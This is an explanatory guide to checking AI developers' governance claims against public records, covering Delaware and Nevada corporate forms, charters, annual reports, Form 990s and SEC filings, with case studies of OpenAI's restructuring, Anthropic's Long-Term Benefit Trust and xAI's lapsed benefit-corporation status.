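# Checking what AI companies say about their own governance against public records

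## Who records what about an AI company

Corporate governance is the rules that determine who owns a company, who sits on its board and what each of them can decide. AI developers often describe their governance on their websites and in interviews. A governance claim is a public statement about a company's legal form, board, committees, owners or controllers. In the United States, state and federal offices collect some of the same facts from companies, often with penalties for false answers, and much of what they collect is public. Checking a governance claim means finding the record that should contain the fact and comparing the two.

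Outsiders have a particular reason to check AI companies' claims about their governance, because several large developers have asked for trust by saying that their structure restrains them. Fan and Nguyen (2025) collect these statements in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that the nonprofit then at the head of its group existed for humanity and not for investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that a trust with power over its board would give its leaders a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market. Fan and Nguyen are sceptical. They argue that nobody has a good measure of progress towards "benefiting humanity" and that it is unclear whether shareholders, affected groups or the general public could sue over a failure. Outsiders can still read the documents behind these promises, even if they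 cannot enforce them.

### The legal forms

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. Its founders create it by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. The owners hold shares and vote them to elect a board of directors, which runs the business or appoints the people who do. A board can have just one member. When Elon Musk founded the AI developer xAI in Nevada in 2023, he was its only director.

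A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but lets them arrange nearly everything else in a private contract called the operating agreement. The founding document that a Delaware LLC files can contain little more than its name and an address for legal papers. OpenAI, L.L.C., one of the companies in OpenAI's group, is an LLC.

Charities have no owners. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* defines a charitable nonstock corporation as one that cannot issue shares, gives nobody a stake in its profits and is exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its co-founder Sam Altman saw having no "duty to shareholders" as an advantage at the time.

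A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The duty is weaker than the name suggests. The Delaware Code does not specify how much weight directors must give the public benefit against profit, and directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant to help. When directors balance the two, they satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the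 balance. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anyone checking whether a company is a PBC can look at the heading of its charter, which must say so, because the company's name may not.

The least familiar form is the purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to achieve an aim. In an ordinary trust, they hold it for named people, such as the grandchildren of the person who set it up. The leading example of a purpose trust in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees hold a special class of Anthropic stock that lets them elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe it as a common law trust under Delaware law. They helped to design it as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well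 informed but not independent. Unlike a Delaware "statutory trust", a common law trust files no certificate with the state, and its founding agreement can stay private.

One developer can be several of these things at once. Anthropic is a corporation and a PBC, and a purpose trust holds some of its shares. Fan and Nguyen describe OpenAI as a chain of entities. A charity controlled a limited partnership through an LLC, and the partnership owned most of a second LLC, in which Microsoft had a minority interest. "OpenAI is a nonprofit" was therefore true of only one entity in the group. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the chain with a nonprofit that controls a PBC. Fan and Nguyen also class xAI as a PBC, but it had given up that status before they published. Checking any claim therefore starts with establishing which legal entity it concerns and on what date.

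### Which document prevails

A company's internal rules are set out in its charter, bylaws and board resolutions, which take legal precedence in that order. State statute takes precedence over all three.

A Delaware charter must give the company's name, its registered agent (the person who accepts legal papers for it), its purpose and its shares. The purpose can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity". If there are several classes of shares, the charter normally sets out the voting and economic rights of each. For example, Class A shares might carry one vote each and Class B shares ten. The Delaware Code also allows the board to set the rights of a class by resolution when it issues the stock. The company then files those terms separately, in a certificate of designation, so a reader who orders only the charter will miss them.

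Much else in a charter is optional. A charter can limit the directors' powers or require a larger majority for certain decisions, but it need not name the current directors or mention safety. It can also make a provision depend on facts outside the document, as long as it explains how those facts affect the provision. For example, a charter might give a class of shares a second board seat once the company has raised a certain sum. Someone reading the charter would learn the sum, but not whether the company has raised it.

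Bylaws are the corporation's internal rules on meetings, directors and officers, such as how many directors make a quorum. Companies usually do not file them with the state. Bylaws may cover almost anything that does not contradict the law or the charter. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Crown Emak Partners v. Kurz* (2010) that a bylaw that conflicts with the statute is void.

Board resolutions are decisions that directors make by vote, such as appointing an officer or setting up a committee. They matter for AI companies because, under the Delaware Code, a board committee has whatever authority the bylaws or a board resolution grant it, within limits. For example, no committee may change the bylaws. If a company announces that its safety committee can stop a model release, the text that would confirm this is probably an unfiled document, meaning a contract, resolution or internal rule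 that has legal force but is not in any public register.

A flaw in a higher-ranking governance document can invalidate decisions that rely on it. Vice Chancellor Laster's *Memorandum Opinion* (2015) in *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* dealt with a company whose bylaws created a chairman with a tie-breaking vote. Delaware law lets a company give one director extra voting power through its charter, but this company had used its bylaws. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* summary, the court found a plausible claim that the bylaws and a board resolution passed in reliance on them were invalid, and sent the matter to an early trial.

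The order also reflects how easily a rule can be changed. Amending a charter normally takes a vote of the board and the stockholders, and the company files the amendment with the state. Stockholders can change the bylaws without telling the state, and so can the board if the charter allows it. The board can usually undo a resolution at its next meeting. A safeguard in the charter is therefore harder to remove and easier for an outsider to see than the same safeguard in a resolution.

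Shareholder agreements are contracts among stockholders, or between stockholders and the company, such as a promise to an investor that the company will not sell itself without the investor's consent. The Delaware Code now expressly permits a corporation to make such promises, including a promise to get a stockholder's approval before it acts, but a term that contradicts the charter cannot be enforced against the company. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, trace the rule to a Court of Chancery decision, *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co.* The court struck down most of a founder's agreement because only a charter could take so much power from the board. In 2024 the legislature changed the law so that contracts could do this too. As a result, an investor's veto that might once have needed to be in the public charter can now be in a private contract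 that outsiders may not be able to see.

An announcement has no place in the ranking because it doesn't bind the company as a charter does. A blog post only describes the company, perhaps inaccurately, and the company can edit it at any time. A false post may still break other laws, such as those against misleading investors or consumers, but it doesn't give a committee any power or a trustee a vote.

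### State company registers

Every corporation and LLC has a home state, whose register holds its founding document and later amendments. Delaware is the usual choice, and the main companies of both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated there. Nevada and Texas matter mostly because of Musk, who incorporated xAI in Nevada and moved the incorporation of Tesla and SpaceX to Texas in 2024.

Delaware corporations must also file a report by March 1 each year. Under the Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter, the report gives the names and addresses of all directors, the main place of business and the number of shares the company may issue. An officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in it commits perjury, so it is much better evidence of who sits on a board than a web page. It lists only the directors serving on the filing date, so one who joins in April and leaves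 the following January may never appear. The report does not list stockholders, and Delaware LLCs do not file one.

Delaware provides little information for free. The table combines four sources from the state's Division of Corporations: its *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026, revised in August), its pages *Accessing Corporate Information* and *Online Status*, and its guide to the free search.

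| Request | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Entity search | Name, file number, formation date, type of entity and registered agent, but not current status | Free |
| Online status | Current status | $10 |
| Online status with tax and history | Status, tax assessment and filing history, but no images of the documents | $20 |
| Plain copy of a filing or annual report | The document | $10 for the first page, $2 for each further page |
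| Certified copy | The document with the state's certification | $50 plus $2 a page |
| Long-form certificate of good standing | Status and a list of every document filed, with dates and times | $175 |

A plain copy of a 20-page charter costs $48, and a certified copy costs $90. The $20 history is worth buying first because it shows whether the company has amended its charter and which documents to order.

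Nevada makes more names public. Corporations there file a yearly list of officers and directors, LLCs file a yearly list of managers or managing members, and the state's free online search shows both. In Texas, two offices hold the records. The Secretary of State keeps the founding documents and charges a dollar for an online search. The Comptroller, the state's tax office, collects a yearly report that names officers and directors, which the public can look up for free.

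A company that does business outside its home state generally has to register in the other state too, and that state's register can hold documents that the home state's lacks. The North Carolina Secretary of State's entry for *OpenAI, L.L.C* has PDFs of the company's July 2024 application to operate in the state, two later changes of address or agent, and a February 2025 annual report. A company can also change its home state. In a case before Delaware Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, a board had proposed turning a Delaware corporation into a Nevada one through a procedure called conversion. After such a move, the old Delaware charter stays on file but no longer governs the company.

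### Tax, charity and securities records

Most charities must file a Form 990 each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The return names directors and senior staff, gives their pay and lists related organisations. It is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and a charity can get a six-month extension, so the newest return often lists the board from the year before last. The IRS posts returns online for free, and a charity must show its own returns to anyone who asks.

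Many states also require charities that operate or raise money there to register and to renew their registration, usually every year. California's attorney general keeps a register that is free to search. New registrants must submit their founding documents, including bylaws, so a charity's internal rules may be public even though a business corporation's would not be.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and publishes company filings in a free database, EDGAR. A company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and attaches its charter and bylaws. It then files annual and quarterly reports, and reports certain events, such as a director's departure, within four business days. Private companies are exempt from nearly all of these requirements. Many that raise money from investors file only a Form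 D, a short notice due within 15 days of the first sale. It names directors and executive officers and states the amount but not the terms.

Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, supervise charities, and Delaware's can also ask a court to dissolve a corporation or stop it from doing business it has no authority to do. Apart from charity registrations, they receive no regular filings from companies. Their other records come from investigating companies or negotiating with them, as California's and Delaware's attorneys general did before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. An office may publish the result or release it on request.

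The full list of a private corporation's owners is its stock ledger, which none of these offices keeps. Under the Delaware Code, the corporation keeps the ledger or has someone keep it on its behalf. Members of the public have no right to see it, but a stockholder with a proper purpose can demand to see it, along with the bylaws and board minutes.

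## Turning an announcement into statements a record can settle

Companies often put several governance facts into one sentence, and the proof of each may be in a different office or in none. Much of the work of a check therefore comes before anyone orders a document. It takes five steps:

1. Copy the exact wording and its date.
2. Split it into single statements.
3. Name the legal entity that each statement is about.
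4. Decide which document would make the statement true.
5. Find out who filed that document and what penalty they face if it is false.

### Wording and date

Exact wording matters because a paraphrase can be stronger than the original. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, California's through a memorandum and Delaware's through a Statement of No Objection. In return, they got commitments about how the nonprofit would control the new company. According to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit has "the sole power and authority to appoint" the company's directors, "as well as the power to remove" them. "Sole" applies only to appointing. But a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*, describes an "exclusive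 authority to appoint and remove". Anyone checking the summary would look for a rule that nobody else can remove a director and, if they didn't find one, might accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise that appears only in the summary.

A checker should also record any conditions attached to a claim. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it wrote that "the Trust will elect a majority of the board within 4 years". Later in the post, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A checker who copies only the quoted sentence will test a stronger claim than Anthropic made. That sentence also doesn't specify whether the four years run from the date of the post or from the creation of the Trust's shares, so the checker should note both dates.

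Web pages change, often without notice, so it is best to save a copy. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* named eight directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In July, OpenAI added two more. The page also gives ownership percentages, but only "as of the closing" of the restructuring in October 2025. A record from late 2026 could show different directors and percentages without proving that the page was wrong for the dates it covered.

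### Splitting the claim

Each statement gives one fact about one entity. If part of a sentence could be true while the rest is false, it needs splitting again. "The Trust elects a majority of the board" contains at least two statements, because the Trust could have the right to elect a majority without having used it. Broad words such as "controls" and "oversees" need replacing with specific actions, such as electing a director or refusing consent to a sale.

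The sentence "the nonprofit controls the company and its safety committee can stop a release" fairly summarizes what OpenAI and the attorneys general announced in October 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation "controls the for-profit business". Control here can't mean owning most of the shares, because at closing the Foundation had 26% and Microsoft had roughly 27%. OpenAI explains on its structure page that special voting rights let the Foundation appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time, which is specific enough to check.

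The sentence involves two legal entities, the company OpenAI Group PBC and a nonprofit Delaware corporation. The nonprofit appears as OpenAI, Inc. in the attorneys general's documents and as the OpenAI Foundation on the company's website. "Its" could refer to either entity, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which reviews the safety of model development and release, is a committee of the nonprofit's board.

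The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) helps identify the documents behind each part of the claim. The nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N. The SSC's authority comes from a written consent of the nonprofit's board and from a contract between the two entities. The sentence therefore splits into six statements.

| Statement | Entity | Document that would settle it | Who has it |
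|---|---|---|---|
| Class N shares elect all the directors | OpenAI Group | Its charter | Delaware's register |
| The holder of Class N can remove directors | OpenAI Group | Its charter | Delaware's register |
| The Foundation holds the Class N shares | OpenAI Group | Its stock ledger | OpenAI Group |
| The nonprofit's board has a safety committee | Foundation | Its bylaws or a board resolution | Foundation |
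| The committee has authority to halt a release | Foundation | The board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | Foundation |
| OpenAI Group must obey the committee | Both | The contract between them | Both, and California's attorney general, who is entitled to a copy |

The last statement is easy to miss. A board can delegate its own powers to a committee, but OpenAI Group is a separate corporation with its own board, so a committee of the nonprofit could not give it orders without a contract or a charter provision.

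The memorandum quotes a few words of the written consent, but they cover only "overseeing and reviewing" safety practices. The power to halt a release appears in a separate paragraph, as something OpenAI told the attorney general. So the published extract does not settle the statement about that power, though the full consent might.

### Ranking sources by the duty behind them

When two sources disagree about a fact, or the document that would settle it is private, it helps to know who is responsible for each source and what consequences they face if it is wrong.

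Press releases and company web pages rank lowest as evidence about a company, because nobody signs them under penalty of perjury or files them with a government office. A press release from an attorney general isn't much better. The attorney general's office has less reason to flatter the company, but it has reason to present its negotiation as a success.

A signed agreement with a regulator ranks somewhat higher. OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would resolve disputes over its memorandum, so the promises in it have legal force. But a promise is weak evidence that the company has kept it. Officials may also sign without checking the facts. The California Attorney General wrote that the office was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it.

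The next level is a charity's Form 990. An officer signs the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) under penalties of perjury, declaring it true, correct and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* makes it a felony to wilfully sign such a return without believing it is correct on every material matter, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or $500,000 for a corporation. An honest mistake is not a crime, though the IRS can charge a large charity $130 a day, up to $65,000, for a return with incorrect information. The standard is looser for facts the charity must get from other people, such as business ties between its directors. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the charity should make reasonable efforts to get these facts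 and may give a reasonable estimate if those efforts fail. Delaware's annual report, which also exposes its signer to a perjury charge, belongs at about the same level.

False sworn testimony carries a heavier penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter, a witness who wilfully states something material without believing it can go to prison for up to five years. In federal court cases, prosecutors can sometimes prove the offence by showing that a witness made two sworn statements that cannot both be true, without proving which is false. Opposing lawyers can also question the witness. But testimony is limited to what the lawyers ask and the witness remembers.

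In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by lawyers at two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, treats this as confirmation that the committee can halt releases. The testimony is good evidence that the committee made two requests, but weaker evidence that it can halt releases, because a company can agree to a request that it had a right to refuse.

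A registration statement for a public share sale ranks above testimony, even though the main threat is a lawsuit rather than prison. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets people who acquired the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Possible defendants include everyone who signed, every director, the underwriting banks, and accountants for the parts they certified. Directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, but the company has no such defence. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone lied, and most don't have to prove that they relied on the statement.

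This liability gives many people a reason to check the text before it is final. But damages depend on how far the shares fell because of the error, so a false sentence about a committee might cost the company little if investors did not care about it. Courts also judge the statement as it stood when it became effective, so a draft doesn't yet carry this liability, and a later change to the board doesn't make the original statement false.

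A charter ranks highest because it creates the facts it describes. If it gives Class N shares the right to elect the directors, they have that right, unless the provision breaks the law. Under the Delaware Code, anyone who signs a charter also affirms, on penalty of perjury, that the facts in it are true. Courts accept a certified copy as evidence of anything the law requires or permits a charter to state, unless someone proves otherwise.

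Even a charter can contain errors after the state accepts it, and the Secretary of State is not liable for accepting a defective document. A company can delay a filing's effective date by up to 90 days, and it can also file a correction that generally applies from the original filing date. A checker should therefore read the effective date and look for later corrections as well as amendments.

The ranking is useful only for comparing sources on the same point. A charter is better evidence than a tax return of which shares elect the directors, but it may not name the current directors.

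### Four grades

Each single statement gets one of four grades, based on how far the available documents can settle it:

- Settled by a public record: anyone can obtain a document that answers the whole statement for the relevant date, and the document either creates the fact or comes from someone with a legal duty to report it accurately.
- Partly settled: public documents answer only part of the statement, answer it for a different date, or report it without creating it or carrying a strong enough duty to settle it.
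- Settled only by an unfiled document: a contract, resolution or internal rule would answer the statement, but no public register holds it.
- Not checkable: no document could answer the statement, usually because it is about motives, predictions or a term that nobody has defined.

A statement's grade doesn't depend on whether it is true. "xAI is a PBC" gets the first grade because a public record settles it, even though it has been false since xAI gave up that status. A true statement can get the last grade. Notes on each check should include the grade, the answer and the date.

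In the OpenAI example, a public record settles the two statements about the rights of Class N shares, because anyone can buy the charter. The Foundation's ownership of those shares is only partly settled, because the restructuring agreements are based on it but the current holder's name is in a private ledger. The memorandum and Kolter's testimony partly settle the committee's existence. Only unfiled documents settle its authority to halt a release and OpenAI Group's duty to obey. California's attorney general may have the contract, but the grade stays the same while the public cannot read it. OpenAI's claim to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" is not checkable.

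Not For Private Gain uses a different scale. It applies the label "presumed compliant" to several commitments for which it reports no sign of a breach. These include the committee's contractual approval right, although the paper notes that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract. This is a reasonable way to monitor a promise, but for a governance claim it would give the company credit for a document that outsiders haven't seen.

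A checker should also grade a rule separately from compliance with it. Not For Private Gain's *November update* reports that OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The charter shows whether that rule exists, but not what directors considered when they approved a particular model.

### Which record settles which claim

The table gives the usual grade for each type of claim at an unlisted Delaware corporation.

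| Claim | Record that could settle it | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charter | Settled by a public record |
| Stated purpose | Charter | Settled by a public record |
| Board members | Annual report to the state, but only for its filing date | Partly settled |
| Who elects the directors | Charter for the rights of each share class; stock ledger for who holds the class | Partly settled |
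| Existence of a committee | Bylaws or board resolution | Settled only by an unfiled document |
| Powers of a committee | Bylaws or board resolution, plus a contract if the committee is to bind another company | Settled only by an unfiled document |
| Owners | Stock ledger | Settled only by an unfiled document |
| Voting control | Charter for votes per share; stock ledger for holdings; any voting agreement among stockholders | Partly settled |
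| Independence of directors | The board's findings under a stated test | Not checkable without a stated test |

The grades improve when a company has to publish more. A registration statement names directors, committees and the largest shareholders. A charity's Form 990 names the directors and gives the number the charity counts as independent, and a state charity register may hold the bylaws.

Independence is the hardest of these claims to grade because the answer depends on the test. Under California's memorandum, most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, and the board decides whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgment. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board passes a test based on employment alone. It also argues that most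 directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector, and that some run companies that are significant customers. Both findings can be correct, so a checker needs to write down the test before counting the directors.

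## Checking a company's legal form in a state register

A company's statement of its legal form is one of the few governance claims that a public record, the charter, can settle completely. But a company can amend its charter without announcing the change. xAI gave up a special legal status in May 2024, and lawyers, journalists and researchers wrote as if it still had that status for more than a year afterwards.

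That status was the benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), a Nevada corporation has the status only while its articles of incorporation, the state's name for a charter, contain a statement that it is a benefit corporation.

### Searching the register

The search starts with the company's registered name, which may differ from its brand. xAI's was X.AI Corp., so a search for "xAI" could miss it. Court papers are a good place to find registered names, because lawyers have to identify each party. xAI joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, and the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) from that month lists 21 OpenAI entities, most with a date of formation. Two of the 21 are the same entity, which began in 2018 as SummerSafe, L.P., became OpenAI, L.P., and converted into OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023.

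A checker should also write down the entity number that the register gives each company. The number normally stays the same when the company changes its name, and it distinguishes companies with nearly identical names.

The next step is to read the filing history. For example, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), printed from Nevada's online business portal on 14 April 2023, gives X.AI Corp.'s entity number (E28915122023-8), formation date (9 March 2023), status ("Active") and the due date of its next annual report. It also lists each filing with its filing date, effective date, number and document type. The company had only two filings then, the articles of incorporation and the initial list of officers and directors, both from 9 March.

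The printout doesn't show whether xAI was a benefit corporation. The entity type is "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter of Nevada law on ordinary corporations, but benefit corporations can form under that chapter too. The articles are labeled "For-Profit", but benefit corporations are also for-profit. The same ambiguity came up at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, where, according to CTV News, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt stressed that all of Musk's companies, including xAI, are for-profit. That was correct, but it would also have been correct in 2023, when xAI was a benefit corporation.

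The text of the articles and their amendments shows the company's legal form, so the third step is to order them. Ordering every amendment is safest, because each may change only one provision and the latest may not concern the company's form. If the company has filed restated articles, which combine the original text with all changes up to that date, the checker can order those and only the later amendments.

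A merger calls for a new search because, under the Nevada statute, it can end benefit status, as can an amendment, a conversion or a share exchange. The surviving company may have a different name and number, and its articles are now the ones to check. xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025 and did not restore its benefit status. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so a claim about the business today also needs checking against SpaceX's registration statement.

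### How xAI gained and lost the status

According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, xAI started in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit corporation and became a benefit corporation by amending its articles in April. The printout from 14 April shows no amendment, so the change probably came in the second half of that month, unless the register was slow to display it. Gizmodo and other outlets did not report the new status until December.

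xAI's stated purpose as a benefit corporation was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes from the statute's definition of "general public benefit", which every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue anyway. A company may add a specific benefit of its own, as Anthropic did in Delaware with its line about advanced AI. The purpose that the Future of Life Institute quotes for xAI mentions neither AI nor safety.

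A second amendment ended the status by 9 May 2024. A Nevada benefit corporation gives up the status by deleting the statement from its articles. Holders of at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares must approve, including classes that normally can't vote. If xAI followed the statute, its investors had a say in the change. The public heard nothing about it, and the statute doesn't require a company to announce that it has given up the status. The company also doesn't have to give a reason in the amendment, so the register cannot show why xAI made the change.

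The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the amendment, and CNBC's Lora Kolodny reported it on 25 August 2025. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* was one of several follow-ups. Anyone could have found the amendment in the fifteen months before CNBC's report by reading xAI's filing history and ordering copies of any new filings.

Kolodny's article contained a small error. 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation* quotes it as saying that Musk "incorporated it as a Nevada public benefit corporation" in 2023. xAI became one through an amendment some weeks after its incorporation. Someone who relied on Kolodny's article might order only the original articles of incorporation, find no statement about benefit status, and wrongly conclude that xAI had never had it.

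### How the outdated claim survived

The November 2024 complaint came six months after the status ended. Its first page describes X.AI Corp. as "a Nevada benefit corporation", and two later paragraphs call it a public benefit corporation. One of them cites the status in explaining that xAI was suing to make sure that AI development proceeds safely "for all stakeholders and society at large." The description helped xAI's argument because the lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning a public mission for profit.

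A verified complaint is one that a party has sworn is true, so it should be better evidence than a press release. This one was still wrong, as the articles and amendments would have shown. Whoever swore to the 107-page complaint may have believed it without looking at xAI's filings, so the error does not prove perjury.

Outsiders repeated the claim that xAI was a benefit corporation. In December 2024, after a funding round valued xAI at $50 billion, the law firm Farrell Fritz wondered in *From Algorithms to Altruism* whether investors had "overlooked" that structure. xAI was no longer a benefit corporation by then.

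OpenAI had strong reason to check, but in its counterclaims of 9 April 2025 it described xAI as "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada" (OpenAI, 2025). The whole sentence, including the street address, matches one in the complaint OpenAI was answering, so OpenAI's lawyers probably copied it. A reader who found the statement in both sides' filings might have taken it as confirmed, when the complaint was probably the only source.

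On 5 May 2025, Fortune (2025) named Anthropic and xAI as AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. On 22 May, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which again described xAI as a benefit corporation on its first page and in two paragraphs. According to a footnote, the court had allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite only certain claims, and they had left the rest of the text alone apart from small edits that followed from those changes. That could explain why the description was still there in May 2025, but not how it got into the complaint in November 2024.

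In July 2025, even the Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies, mistakenly listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation. The entry cited two news sites and a 2014 notice from Nevada's Secretary of State, none of which could show what xAI had filed in 2024. It also gave a different registered purpose, "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". The institute corrected the legal form in its next edition.

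Each of these sources was accurate as of some date. xAI had been a benefit corporation for about a year, and sources could cite genuine reports from that period. A checker should therefore record the date of the latest filing they have read as well as the date of the search.

### The reports a benefit corporation owes

Benefit status also brings a duty to report, so a checker can look for the company's benefit reports. In Nevada, the company must send every shareholder a benefit report each year, within 120 days of the end of its financial year or together with any other annual report. The report must describe how the company pursued its public benefit, how much it achieved and what hindered it. It must also give the board's opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect and, if so, how.

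The report must also assess the company's social and environmental performance against a standard written by an independent organisation. The company can do this assessment itself, and nobody has to audit or certify the result. The Decoder incorrectly reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year.

States differ in how much of this the public can see. Minnesota is the easiest to check because its statute *Annual Benefit Report* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) requires the company to file its report with the Secretary of State before 1 April and pay a $35 fee.

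| State | How often | Who must receive the report | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Every year | Shareholders | Yes, on the company's website, or on request if it has none |
| Delaware | At least every two years | Stockholders | Only if the charter or bylaws require it, or the company chooses to publish |
| Minnesota | Every year | The Secretary of State | Yes, as a state filing |

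A Nevada company may omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information from the public version of its report. The state register doesn't hold these reports, so the place to look for one from xAI is its website, including archived copies from 2024.

Probably no more than one report came due. If xAI's financial year was the calendar year, the 120-day deadline after the end of 2023 fell on 29 April 2024, about ten days before the last date on which the status can have ended. If xAI planned to send the report with another annual report to shareholders, even that one might not have been due before the status ended. The Future of Life Institute's entry on xAI mentions the duty to publish but does not cite a report. A missing report would therefore show, at worst, that xAI missed one deadline shortly before it gave up the status.

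A public record settles the claim about xAI's legal form. It is harder to establish whether xAI sent shareholders a report, because delivery leaves no public trace, so the claim that xAI met its reporting duty is partly settled at best.

### How much the status changes

The main legal difference is what directors may do when profit and the public interest conflict. Suppose a board wants to delay a profitable AI model because of safety concerns. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can delay it if they believe this serves stockholders in the long run, for instance by avoiding lawsuits. Directors of a Delaware PBC can delay it even if they expect stockholders to lose money overall, as long as they have balanced the interests involved. Farrell Fritz adds that a benefit corporation's board may find it easier to defend rejecting a hostile takeover bid, even one that offers investors the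 best short-term price.

The gap between ordinary and benefit corporations is narrower in Nevada, where the general corporation law already lets directors consider employees, customers and society. Directors of a benefit corporation must consider them, along with the environment and the company's public benefit. They do not have to put any of these interests first unless the company has stated that it will give priority to a specific benefit named in its articles.

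Few people can enforce even this. The Nevada statute allows a lawsuit over the public benefit only by:

- the company itself
- a director
- a shareholder with at least 2% of a class or series of shares
- an owner of at least 5% of the company's parent
- anyone else whom the articles or bylaws authorise

At a valuation of $50 billion, 2% of all xAI's shares would have been worth $1 billion, though an investor in a small series could reach the threshold with much less. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 entry stated that Nevada's attorney general could sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, but the attorney general is not on the statute's list of who can sue. Members of the public are not on it either, so they have a right to read the yearly report but can't sue under the statute if the company never posts it. If a lawsuit succeeded, the court could order the company to follow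 the rules and pay the other side's costs, but not to pay damages for failing to create public benefit.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that legal form makes much difference in practice. She compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest", largely because training and running AI models is expensive. The weak enforcement rules fit her argument. But a comparison of three companies under similar commercial pressure can't show how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation. The xAI case adds little evidence either way, because xAI held the status for only about a year and a register does not show whether any board decision depended on it.

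Dropping the status can still matter because it ends both the board's duty to consider the public benefit and the public's right to a yearly report, including the board's account of any failures. Two-thirds of every class must agree to the change, which gives some protection against a founder or a single group of investors who want it, though this did not prevent the change at xAI.

Most AI startups never take on the status. The Information's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* counted 4 nonprofits or benefit corporations among the 96 US-incorporated startups in its database of generative AI companies. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer at Sidley Austin, told the publication that these structures "create friction for investors". The friction can't be prohibitive, since Lévesque cites figures showing that Anthropic, a PBC, had raised more than $30 billion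 by September 2025. The Information's article also names xAI as a well-known exception to the usual structure. If xAI was among the four, the count is one too high for any date after the May 2024 amendment.

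## Reading a charter to see who elects the board

A charter's heading shows that a company is a PBC, but finding out who elects its directors takes more reading because the rule is usually spread over the terms of each share class, the article on the board, the definitions and the article on amendments. Anthropic's charter is a good one to practise on because the company has made specific claims about it, several people have bought copies from Delaware and written about them, and the versions differ in ways that affect who elects the board.

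In 2023 Anthropic promised the Trust a majority of the board, subject to the stockholders' power to change the arrangement. The plan was already two years old. According to an Anthropic footnote, the company's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic says it used the time in between to improve the legal design. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that launching a model early brings a clear economic advantage, while more testing gives more confidence that the model is safe. He did not want the company to be "railroaded" into a launch.

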